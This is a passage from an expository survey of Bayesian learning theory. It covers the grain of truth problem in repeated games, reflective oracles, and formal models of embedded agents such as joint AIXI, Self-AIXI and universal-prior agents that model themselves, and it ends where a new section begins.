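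These results concern agents that face the same problem repeatedly. In many real decisions, today's action also changes tomorrow's circumstances, as when saving changes a person's wealth. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, proves that equilibria exist for agents facing such decisions under certain monotonicity conditions. He also derives an upper limit on how much worse off a false model can leave an agent in the long run, compared with a correct one. He analyzes the equilibria themselves and remarks that learning over time in such settings is still not well studied.

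### When a learner could notice

An agent can't use Bayes' rule to reject all its hypotheses at once, but someone who compared its forecasts with its results might notice a problem. The monopolist expects to sell 6.7 units at the high price but sells about 2, a gap of more than four standard deviations each time. The bettor expects to win about 50 of 100 bets but wins about 25. A routine statistical check would quickly reveal either problem.

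A learner can build such a check into the prior by reserving a little probability for other accounts of how the data arise. The learner's conclusions then depend heavily on the details. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes a result by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz (2015) about two people trying to learn which of two states the world is in. They have slightly different ideas of how often a certain signal occurs in each state, and each allows a tiny chance that the frequency is something else. If the signal occurs as often as the first person expected, that person becomes nearly certain of the state. The second person finds the frequency strange, treats it as uninformative, and keeps their original opinion. Without the tiny doubts, both would have expected to agree in the end.

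Checks of this kind can detect a false model only if its forecasts differ from the results, and some false models produce no such difference. Esponda and Pouzo show that the misfit K(σ, θ) is zero exactly when the hypothesis is right about every action the agent takes. This is true of the commuter, and of the manager once her budget reaches 8. Her hypothesis then gives the correct distribution of profits, so testing her recent results can't show that it is false, and she would have to try a different budget. If she went back to 10, she would expect a profit of 19.2 and get 20, and no single estimate of the market would explain her results under both budgets. But she is by now almost certain that the market's strength is 8, so she expects this experiment to cost her 0.4 and teach her nothing.

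## Priors over other reasoners and the grain of truth problem

Players in a game have to predict other players who are trying to predict them. For a single learner estimating a coin's bias, realizability is at worst an optimistic assumption, because the bias doesn't depend on the learner's prior. In a game, each player's prior determines her best strategy, and realizability requires the other players' priors to give that strategy positive weight. Changing one prior can therefore change which strategies the others must include, and it isn't obvious that any set of priors can meet all these requirements at once.

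### Two players who learn about each other

In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

Suppose each player believes the other is flipping a coin of unknown bias, and estimates that bias by Laplace's rule. Each shows the side that seems more likely to win, or heads if there is a tie. Anna then alternates between runs of heads and runs of tails, starting with heads, and her runs last 3, 7, 11 and 15 rounds, and so on. Ben's runs last 1, 5, 9 and 13 rounds, and so on. After 10,000 rounds, the runs are about 280 rounds long. Yet each player still gives heads a probability within 0.01 of one half, even though the other's next choice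 is already determined.

Neither player's prior contains the other's actual strategy, because both priors contain only coin-flip strategies and the best response to such a prior is a deterministic rule that depends on the history. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, discuss this failure and note that the overall frequencies of heads and tails still approach those of the equilibrium. Someone who only counted heads and tails might therefore conclude that the players had learned to play the equilibrium.

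If Anna added Ben's rule to her prior, she would soon recognise it and win every round. But if Ben added Anna's old rule to his prior at the same time, his best response would change, and he would no longer use the rule she added. She could add his new rule too, but he may be making a similar change, so each player's prior may never contain the rule the other is using.

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the strategies that the other players use. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad class of strategies that contains the best responses of players whose priors are spread over that class.

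### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever, observe every move, and value later payoffs less than earlier ones. Each player knows her own payoffs and chooses a best response to her private beliefs about the others' strategies. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if everyone's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

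The prediction result is an instance of merging of opinions. If Anna's prior gives Ben's strategy positive weight, her forecasts of all future play converge to the true probabilities. The equilibrium result follows because a best response to nearly correct forecasts is nearly a best response to what the others actually do. The players may still be wrong about how the others would react to moves that nobody makes, as the commuter was about the bridge she never took.

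Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Say two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. For every round t, the class of strategies contains one in which a player cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also contains the strategy of never being the first to defect.

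Every best response to a prior over this class is also in the class. Once either player has defected, all the strategies defect forever, so the best reply is to defect as well. Until then, a player only has to decide when to stop cooperating, and each possible stopping time corresponds to a strategy in the class.

For instance, suppose a payoff is worth 10 per cent less for every round of delay, and a player thinks her opponent will either defect from round 11 onwards or never defect first. If she thinks the defection is more than about 90 per cent likely, she should defect first, in round 10. Otherwise she should keep cooperating unless her opponent defects. Both plans are in the class, so such players have a grain of truth whatever weights they start with. They end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting forever from some round on.

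Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the class in this example loses this property if one adds tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. When both players are defecting, a player who suspects that her opponent is copying her may find it worthwhile to cooperate for a round or two to find out, since this may restore cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged class tests the opponent this way.

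A class that contains only the strategies of a single equilibrium also satisfies the condition trivially, but then the players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many strategies.

### What the impossibility results rule out

John Nachbar argued in 1997 and 2005 that no class of an intermediate size would do either, if it met some natural conditions. His result, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise it, covers repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others and in which it helps to know the opponent's action in advance. Matching pennies is such a game. Nachbar proved that no class of strategies has all four of these properties:

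- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class remains the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart there, which takes only actions that the randomising strategy takes with more than some fixed probability.
- Each player has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see if Anna's best response is deterministic. Since the class allows swaps, it contains a strategy for Ben that computes Anna's next coin and shows the opposite. Anna has to be able to learn this strategy. But if she can predict Ben's next coin, her best response is to match it, and her actual strategy never does. Ben's strategy works like Putnam's adversarial sequence, except that it belongs to the class.

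Foster and Young assume that the players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. They make no assumption about the players' beliefs, and the players need not be Bayesian. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. Nature draws each player's tastes once, before the first round, from a continuous range.

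Suppose for now that the players care only about the current round. If Anna is certain to show tails and Ben predicts this, he will show heads. If she predicts that, she should show heads herself, which contradicts the assumption that she shows tails. So both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when heads and tails give that player exactly the same expected payoff.

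Suppose Ben gets −1 if both show heads, −1.2 if both show tails, 1.1 if he alone shows heads and 0.9 if Anna alone does. He is indifferent between heads and tails only if he assigns probability exactly 23/42 to Anna showing heads. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so his learning rule can produce at most that many different forecasts. If his payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts makes him indifferent is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds, so in every round at least one player makes a bad prediction.

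James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Extending it to patient players is harder because they might settle into predictable patterns without randomising, and because indifference between two long-run plans is no longer a simple linear equation in the payoffs. Foster and Young prove the extension for two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability one at least one player's forecasts never become accurate, even allowing for a few mistakes, and play doesn't approach equilibrium. The theorem covers every learning rule that relies only on observed actions.

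Together with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, this implies that the priors of rational Bayesian players in such games almost never contain a grain of truth.

### Reflective oracles

Two players who try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because Anna's program has to run Ben's, which has to run Anna's. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this, the reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. Each query to a reflective oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. The program can flip coins, and it can query the same oracle. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the programs output 0 or 1, and the oracle is reflective if its answers obey two rules for every query:

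if T outputs 1 on input x with probability above p, the answer is 1

if T outputs 0 on input x with probability above 1 − p, the answer is 0

If neither rule applies, the oracle can give either answer or choose between them at random. This happens when a program outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and it can also happen when a program sometimes runs forever. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5. For p from 0.3 to 0.5, neither rule applies.

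The oracle has to randomise because a program can be designed to contradict it. The program queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, in effect asking whether the program outputs 1 with probability above one half. If the oracle answers 1, the program outputs 0, and vice versa.

Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program outputs 0 with probability r. If r is above one half, the second rule requires the answer 0, so r would have to be zero. If r is below one half, the program outputs 1 with probability above one half, and the first rule requires r to be one. Only r = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half and neither rule applies. If the program used p = 0.3, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

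The road builders who wanted to disprove the map could defeat every map. They could also defeat a published forecast that gave each route a probability of one half, by reading it and then always going east. A program can't do this to the oracle. By querying the oracle with different values of p, it can narrow down its own probability to between 0.499 and 0.501, or to any desired precision. But it can never determine that the probability is exactly one half, so it can't be written to act differently when that is the case.

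A single oracle can satisfy the rules for every program at once, though this isn't obvious. The proof represents an oracle as an infinite list giving, for each query, the probability that the answer is 1. Any such list determines how often each program outputs 0 or 1. From those frequencies, the rules determine whether the answer to each query must be 1, must be 0, or may be 1 with any probability. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this process, meaning a list whose own probabilities are among those the rules permit.

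For the contrary program, the only permitted value is 1 when r is below one half and 0 when r is above it. At exactly one half, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted. A graph of the permitted values therefore stays at 1 until r reaches one half, drops vertically to 0 and stays there. The diagonal line where the permitted value equals r must cross this drop. Without randomisation, the graph would have a gap at one half, and the diagonal would pass through it. A general fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to all queries together, and John Nash used a theorem of the same kind to prove that equilibria exist.

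That proof doesn't show how to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm for it. The algorithm takes the first k queries, runs their programs for k steps, and looks for answers, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, that don't yet break the rules. It then increases k and refines the answers, backtracking if it gets stuck. Each k allows only finitely many sets of answers, so the algorithm eventually stops revising its choice for that k. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can approximate it, as with the Solomonoff prior, but there is no general way to know when the answers are close.

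### A class that contains its own best responses

The proposed class contains every strategy that a program with access to a particular reflective oracle can carry out, including all computable strategies and many that query the oracle about other players. A program that sometimes fails to produce an action still counts, because the oracle's answers fill in the missing probability. In the example above, Wyeth and colleagues would require the answers to switch from 1 to 0 at a single value of p between 0.3 and 0.5, and would then treat the program as outputting 1 with that probability. Every program therefore yields a complete strategy, so one can list all the programs and give each a positive prior weight without first finding out which ones always stop.

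A program with the oracle can also compute the Bayes mixture of these strategies, so Anna can calculate her expected earnings from heads and from tails to any precision. The remaining difficulty is that if the two values are equal, a program that compares them digit by digit never finds a difference and so never chooses.

The oracle solves this with one query. Scale the values to lie between 0 and 1, and let T be a program that outputs 1 with probability

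½ + ½ · (value of heads − value of tails)

Anna queries the oracle about T with p = 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5, T outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the oracle answers 1. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomise, but either action is then a best response. So a program with the oracle can play Anna's best response, which therefore belongs to the class over which she and Ben spread their beliefs. The same construction works for more than two actions by comparing them two at a time.

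Wyeth and colleagues combine this with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If the players know the repeated game, have computable payoffs and use priors of this kind, then with probability one their play eventually comes as close as desired to that of an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future end up showing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian never needs to randomise. The randomness arises when both sides are equally good for Anna, because the oracle then chooses for her with a probability consistent with what the others expect.

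Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the class lacks the third of his properties. A strategy can query the oracle in round t about the t-th program on the list and do the opposite of the answer. If that program is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so none of them can be this strategy's counterpart.

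Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that payoffs can take any value in a continuous range, whereas this class is countable and covers only computable payoffs. A draw from a continuous range has probability zero of being computable, so both theorems can be true. The countable case is arguably the relevant one, since any agent built from a finite program has computable payoffs, but that doesn't explain the exact ties. In this construction, the oracle can make the two actions equal in value through the probabilities it assigns to programs that don't halt. For players with ordinary learning rules, a tie would usually still be a coincidence.

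Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's result followed immediately from their construction. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, find that the earlier paper neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the class of strategies the theorem needs. The earlier paper concentrated on unknown games, where the players don't simply maximise expected reward. It also stated that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof and extend the oracles from two symbols to any finite number.

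### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing what game it is, or even that there is another player. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but would win all of them by always showing heads. The second wins one third but would win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

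Both agents keep to these strategies because their dogmatic priors make them nearly certain that any departure would bring zero reward forever. Each prior gives positive weight to the true environment, including the other agent, so the agents learn to forecast their own rewards accurately. But they never test the alternatives, and their play never approaches an equilibrium.

Thompson sampling avoids this, because an agent that draws environments at random from its posterior eventually tests the alternatives. The grain of truth property requires the class to contain this procedure too, and the two papers show that it does. Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior weights to be computable and sum to one, because otherwise an agent can't reliably draw from them.

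By the theorem, if all the players use Thompson sampling in this way, the probability that a player's strategy is within any given margin of a best response tends to one in any computable game. This holds for cooperative and competitive games with any finite number of players, whether or not the game is repeated. The players still don't learn how others would respond to moves they never make. They can also make irreversible mistakes, as a single Thompson sampler can.

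### One oracle for everyone

All these results assume that the players consult the same reflective oracle, but many such oracles exist and they can disagree. Suppose Anna's program queries the oracle about whether Ben's program outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the answer. Ben's program does the same with Anna's. An oracle can consistently answer 1 to both queries, answer 0 to both, or flip a fair coin for each. If Anna uses an oracle of the first kind and Ben uses one of the second, she outputs 1 and he outputs 0, although each expected the other's output to match.

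Sharing the oracle therefore amounts to agreeing beforehand on how to settle questions that reasoning alone leaves open. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this assumption in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption matters less if the other player is an ordinary computer program, because Anna's class contains all the computable strategies whichever reflective oracle she uses. But if Ben uses a different oracle, his strategy may be outside Anna's class, and then she has no grain of truth.

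The guarantees also either allow errors for a long time or set no time limit. The bounds for a single learner still apply to Anna's forecasts of Ben's moves, but they depend on how much weight she gives his strategy. If his program is 10,000 bits long and its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the bound allows her forecast to be off by more than 0.1 in about 350,000 rounds on average. The equilibrium theorems give no such number. They establish only that the players eventually reach equilibrium, and a player who discounts the future may care little about rounds that late.

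### Equal power and small size

AIXI is more powerful than any environment in its prior, so its prior excludes environments that contain another AIXI. Leike and colleagues remark that Bayesian agents usually need to be more powerful than their environments. With reflective oracles, however, Anna and Ben can each include the other in their class of hypotheses, and neither has to be more powerful than the other.

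But the two agents are equals because both have access to an oracle that no computer can fully reproduce. Each considers every program, including those far too long for any physical agent to store. The oracle lets an agent model another as powerful as itself, but it doesn't solve the problem of being smaller than the world. Because the oracle is limit-computable, an agent could approximate it by stopping the search for it early. The answers would then be consistent only for the programs and running times already checked, and they might change completely if the search continued.

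Wyeth and colleagues suggest that the theory may still loosely describe people. People reasonably treat others as having about as much computing power as themselves, and because that power is limited, their reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle models one way it might stop, in which everyone reaches the same consistent answer. But real players may stop at different points. If Anna stops after considering what Ben expects her to do, and Ben reasons one step further, he can predict her but she can't predict him. The convergence theorems don't apply to this pair because Anna's prior leaves out Ben's strategy.

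## Agents that include themselves in their own predictions

With a reflective oracle, Anna can hold a prior that contains Ben's strategy. She has no beliefs about her own next move, because she chooses it rather than predicting it. Similarly, AIXI's hypotheses give the probabilities of observations given its actions, but don't describe where those actions come from. This makes them incomplete for an agent inside the world, whose actions are physical events. Whatever produces those actions may also produce other things the agent observes, such as the behaviour of a copy of it.

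### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

A program can approximate the probabilities in any of AIXI's hypotheses from below, with estimates that only rise and that converge to the right value. The same is true of AIXI's mixture of these hypotheses, but not of its choices. To choose between two actions, AIXI has to determine which has the higher expected reward, and approximations can't always settle that. "Left" may lead by 0.60 to 0.58 after an hour of computation and trail after a year, and no general procedure can determine when the order is final. A world that contains AIXI has to produce these choices, so it is harder to compute than anything in AIXI's hypothesis class. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that even a version of AIXI that accepts nearly optimal actions remains outside the class.

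Many researchers have therefore assumed that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof and didn't find one, so he and Hutter examined the most direct modification of AIXI they could think of.

### Joint AIXI

Joint AIXI treats its whole history of alternating actions and observations as a single sequence and predicts it with a Solomonoff prior. A hypothesis therefore gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, just as it does when it predicts observations well. The agent plans by looking ahead as AIXI does, but it takes into account what each possible action would indicate about the world.

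Suppose a company makes two models of robot. One is sent to sound buildings and takes the stairs on 80 per cent of trips. The other is sent to buildings with hidden damage and takes the stairs on 20 per cent of trips. A robot doesn't know which model it is and gives each a probability of one half. Being in a sound building has a value of 1 to the robot, being in a damaged one has a value of 0, and taking the stairs subtracts 0.1. If the robot updates on its own action, taking the stairs raises the probability of a sound building to 0.8 and taking the lift lowers it to 0.2, so the stairs seem to be worth 0.7 and the lift 0.2. If it updates only on observations, the probability stays at one half, and the stairs are worth 0.4 and the lift 0.5.

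An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news to receive, here taking the stairs. Under causal decision theory, it considers only what each action causes, and takes the lift. Wyeth and Hutter point out that joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory.

The robot's conclusion is also poorly justified. A robot that reasons this way takes the stairs in both kinds of building, so its choice is not evidence of which kind it is in. Neither of its hypotheses describes a robot that chooses by planning. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also fail to describe how it chooses, because its choices are again harder to compute than its hypotheses. The sequence it has to predict therefore comes from a process outside its prior.

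Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can make predictions much worse, even in a very simple environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the observation repeats it. They adapt a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the next observation being a copy never becomes reliably high. The joint mixture's total log loss on the observations grows without limit. AIXI's usual mixture includes the copying environment as a hypothesis, so its loss on the same observations stays below a constant.

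The relative bound still applies to the joint mixture, but it covers actions and observations together. Under one hypothesis, the actions are coin flips and the observations copy them. Over 1,000 steps this hypothesis loses 1,000 bits, all on the actions. If the mixture predicts the actions somewhat better than chance and loses only 900 bits on them, it can lose about 100 bits on the observations without breaking the bound. Such losses on the observations can continue indefinitely only if the sequence of actions is incomputable. If the actions follow a computable rule, that rule and the copying together form one of the hypotheses, and the convergence theorems apply.

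Normalising the mixture matters a great deal here. Because some programs stop producing output, the mixture assigns some probability to the sequence ending. Normalisation removes this probability by dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum. For example, if the mixture gives 0.6 to a copy, 0.01 to the opposite symbol and 0.39 to the sequence ending, normalisation raises the probability of a copy to about 0.98.

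Wyeth and Hutter show that after normalisation, the joint mixture eventually predicts any deterministic computable environment almost perfectly, whatever the actions, as long as the environment never stops producing observations. The copying environment meets these conditions. So when the unnormalised mixture fails on it, nearly all the missing probability must be going to the sequence ending, and hardly any to the wrong symbol. However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance.

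Both theorems let an adversary choose the actions, because nobody has found a useful guarantee about the actions joint AIXI would choose. Joint AIXI may never produce a damaging sequence of actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments, so the common belief that it fails remains unproved.

Another variant keeps the joint hypotheses but weights each one only by how well it predicted the observations. In predicting observations, this mixture loses at most a constant number of bits relative to either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's. The agent's actions no longer shift the weights directly, although the actions may still serve as evidence within an individual hypothesis.

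### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a different design, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. For each available action, it calculates the reward it expects if it takes that action and then behaves as predicted, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

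This requires much less planning than AIXI. As Self-AIXI keeps choosing the best next step, its self-model assigns more probability to its continuing to do so, and the predicted future improves. But the process can get stuck. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 2 now, or walk to a second room where it can take 10 or leave with nothing. If its self-model assigns only a 10 per cent probability to taking the 10, the walk seems worth 1, so the agent takes the 2. In the second room it would certainly take the 10, because one step of lookahead is enough there. But it never goes there, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model.

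Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's, but Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, say that the proof relies on unjustified assumptions. They fix this by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. The agent in the example then sometimes walks to the second room by chance and takes the 10. Once its self-model gives taking the 10 there a probability above 20 per cent, the agent starts choosing to go to that room.

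The proof relies on random exploration giving every action some minimum probability. If one action in ten is random and there are two actions to choose from, each has a probability of at least 0.05, so any particular series of five actions has a probability of at least one in 3.2 million. Merging of opinions makes the agent's forecasts accurate on average over the actions it might take. Once the average error is small enough, the error after any given five actions must also be small, even if the agent hardly ever takes them. This requires the average error to be millions of times smaller than the error allowed after those five actions.

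Kim and Lee conclude that the agent eventually performs within a chosen margin of the best policy. The margin can't shrink to zero while the agent keeps taking random actions. An agent that explores this way forever will also eventually try any irreversible action that remains available to it.

The theorem requires a grain of truth about the agent itself, meaning that the mixture over policies must include the policy the agent follows. That policy in turn depends on the mixture. Catt and colleagues left open whether any mixture meets this condition, and Wyeth and colleagues showed that reflective oracles provide one that does.

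Leaving out the model of the environment doesn't remove the difficulty. Kim and Lee also describe an agent called AIQI, which predicts only the total reward that will follow each action. That reward depends on what the agent does later, so its hypotheses must again include the consequences of its own policy. AIQI also learns poorly from records of other agents' behaviour, because it learns what each action is worth to an agent that keeps behaving that way, which may be very different from what the action is worth to AIQI.

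### One prior over agent and environment

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its observations, so it can't use what it learns about its own program to infer anything about the programs around it. Meulemans and colleagues design agents that can do this. Each of the agents' hypotheses is a "universe", a rule that covers actions and observations together by pairing a policy with an environment. Bayes' rule updates the weights after every action and every observation, as in joint AIXI.

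Predicting one's own actions does not by itself change anything. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each universe's weight is simply the weight of its policy times the weight of its environment, an agent that plans all the way ahead behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that has no self-model. What matters is whether the prior links particular policies to particular environments, which they measure by

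similarity = log [ w(universe) / ( w(policy) · w(environment) ) ]

A Solomonoff prior over universes always creates such links between an agent's policy and its environment. Suppose a world contains two agents, each with a program of 1,000 bits. Describing both programs takes about 2,000 bits if they are unrelated, but only about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the same program twice if they are copies. The world with the copies therefore gets about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of any particular world with two unrelated programs of that size. If the agent lives among copies of itself, the relative bound on its log loss is about 1,000 bits tighter than for an agent that treats policy and environment as independent.

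Meulemans and colleagues caution that a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. Agents with different priors may also act differently, and because an agent's actions are part of the universe it has to predict, they may face different forecasting problems.

This dependence on the prior also makes the grain of truth hard to guarantee. The robot on the stairs could add the hypothesis that it plans and takes the stairs in both kinds of building. If it became confident of this, taking the stairs would no longer be good news about the building. It would then take the lift, making the hypothesis false. As with Anna and Ben, the class of hypotheses has to contain the behaviour of an agent that uses that same class to plan.

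Meulemans and colleagues offer two constructions that achieve this. One extends reflective oracles from environments to universes. The other is new: the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use that same predictor. They prove that it exists. With a grain of truth, merging of opinions applies to the whole history, so the agent's forecasts of its own actions and of everything it will observe converge to the true probabilities. The mixture must also always give every possible action a positive probability, or the agent would divide by zero when it considered an action it was certain not to take. Including a hypothesis on which everything is random ensures this.

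### Agents that resemble each other

One striking consequence concerns the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The players meet repeatedly but care only about the current round, so in ordinary game theory both always defect.

Both players are embedded Bayesian agents with the same program, though neither knows this. Each assigns, say, a 10 per cent probability to the other being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is an independent draw from a large class of deterministic strategies. If the other is a copy, it will make the same move, so the agent's payoff is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the other is unrelated, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. The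 agent therefore cooperates as soon as it believes the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

At the start it doesn't, so both agents defect. But copies always make the same move and unrelated strategies often don't, so each round of matching moves is evidence that the other agent is a copy. Suppose that 2 per cent of the strategies in the class, by weight, would defect forever, and that half of the rest drop out in each round by cooperating. The probability of a copy is 44 per cent after three rounds of mutual defection and 58 per cent after four, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If 20 per cent of the strategies would defect forever, the probability of a copy never exceeds 36 per cent, and the agents never cooperate. In both cases their behaviour is in the class, so they have a grain of truth and their forecasts become accurate.

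Meulemans and colleagues call this kind of outcome a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about what its own actions indicate, and experience doesn't contradict those beliefs. They prove that in repeated games, agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium.

A causal decision theorist would reject this reasoning, because the other player's move doesn't depend causally on one's own, and defecting yields 1 more whichever move the other player makes. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible, so the cooperation they derive isn't an independent argument for the rule. Their other reason is that today's large AI models also predict by conditional probabilities and have no easy way to represent an action as an intervention from outside.

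Cooperation also depends on what each agent believes about a move that neither makes any more. As both keep cooperating, each gives its own defection a probability that approaches zero. In the limit, the probability of the other's move given one's own defection is undefined, and the equilibrium has to specify it separately. If the agent believes that its own defection would go with the other's, defecting seems to be worth 1 and cooperation is stable. If it believes that it would defect alone, defecting seems to be worth 3. The two beliefs fit the observed play equally well. (The commuter's belief about the bridge was beyond the reach of her evidence for a similar reason, but she could have tested it by driving across.)

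Joint AIXI, Self-AIXI and these embedded Bayesian agents all learn purely by conditioning. Demski and Garrabrant hold that an embedded agent can't do this. If "embedded" only means that the agent is part of what it predicts, the agents with a grain of truth are counterexamples. But like Anna and Ben with their oracle, they need computing power that no physical agent has. Joint AIXI doesn't use a reflective oracle, but it lacks a grain of truth.

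### Finding oneself in a physical world

All of these agents still receive their observations through a labelled channel. Their hypotheses are rules for a stream of actions and observations, and don't have to specify what the agent is made of or where it is. Physical theories have a different form. For example, the two rules of the Game of Life and a starting pattern determine the state of every square at every later step, but they don't assign a probability to "the next observation is 1" until someone specifies which squares belong to the agent and which of their states count as observing a 1.

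Researchers at MIRI named the problem of learning in this setting naturalized induction. In a series of essays on it, Rob Bensinger called the missing link between a physical state and an agent's data a bridge hypothesis. The agent has to be uncertain about both the bridge and the physics. If a robot's camera image suddenly turns green, the light in the room may have changed, or a loose wire may have changed how the robot's data correspond to the light. An agent certain of its bridge hypothesis would have to explain every sensor fault as an event in the room.

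A Solomonoff prior already contains bridges implicitly. One program that produces the right observations simulates a universe, finds a particular machine in it, and prints what that machine's sensors register. The program's length includes the instructions for finding and reading the machine. Pointing to one square in a grid of a million by a million takes about 40 bits, and the rule for reading the sensor takes more. A sufficiently contrived bridge could extract any history from any universe, but the prior penalizes its length. A bridge that lists 1,000 patternless bits of data is itself about 1,000 bits long.

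Bridges therefore fit easily into Bayesian learning, and the agent can keep conditioning. However, it has to spread its prior over many possible locations and readings. It also has a problem if the universe contains several copies of it, because the physics then doesn't determine which copy's observations are its own.

Nate Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), tried to state the problem as precisely as Solomonoff had stated his. Solomonoff's predictor stands outside its environment, so log loss provides an obvious score. In the naturalized version, the agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains it and carries out its computations. Scoring an agent on this problem requires a prior over such universes and, for each of them, a rule for what counts as the agent and its data. The bridge then reappears in the definition of the problem, where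 the person who writes the definition has to supply it. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory, also starts from physical hypotheses but works with credal sets.)

The difference between a stream and a physical world matters most when something threatens the agent. Suppose an anvil is about to fall on the computer that runs AIXI. AIXI can predict that its observations will go blank or stop, but it can't represent the anvil as changing how it chooses, because its hypotheses don't cover what produces its actions. A joint hypothesis can predict that the machine's output will be stuck at 0 afterwards, and an agent might come to believe this after watching anvils fall on similar machines.

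Whether the agent then avoids the anvil depends on how it plans. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent that computes the best possible policy ignores its self-model and optimises over every future action, so it would plan as if it could still choose after the anvil had landed. An agent that optimises only its next action, and uses its self-model to predict the later ones, would foresee that its output will be stuck and could take the lost reward into account.

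Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in removing the boundary, in "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (2012). In their most extreme model, which Wyeth and Hutter describe briefly, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The universe's rules run those bits and may also alter or erase them. The agent has no fixed input or output channel and needs no bridge. It doesn't need beliefs, so it might not condition on anything. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the string of bits, up to some maximum length, that leads to the highest expected utility if someone places it in the world at the start.

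The definition assumes that a designer with a prior over possible universes calculates that expectation and compares every string before any of them runs. The designer is outside all these universes, as Alexei is outside his video game. A real designer would be a small part of the universe, and to choose the string she would need the kind of world-model that the definition was meant to do without. Wyeth and Hutter object instead that the model assumes too little. They think it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence.

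## Uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply

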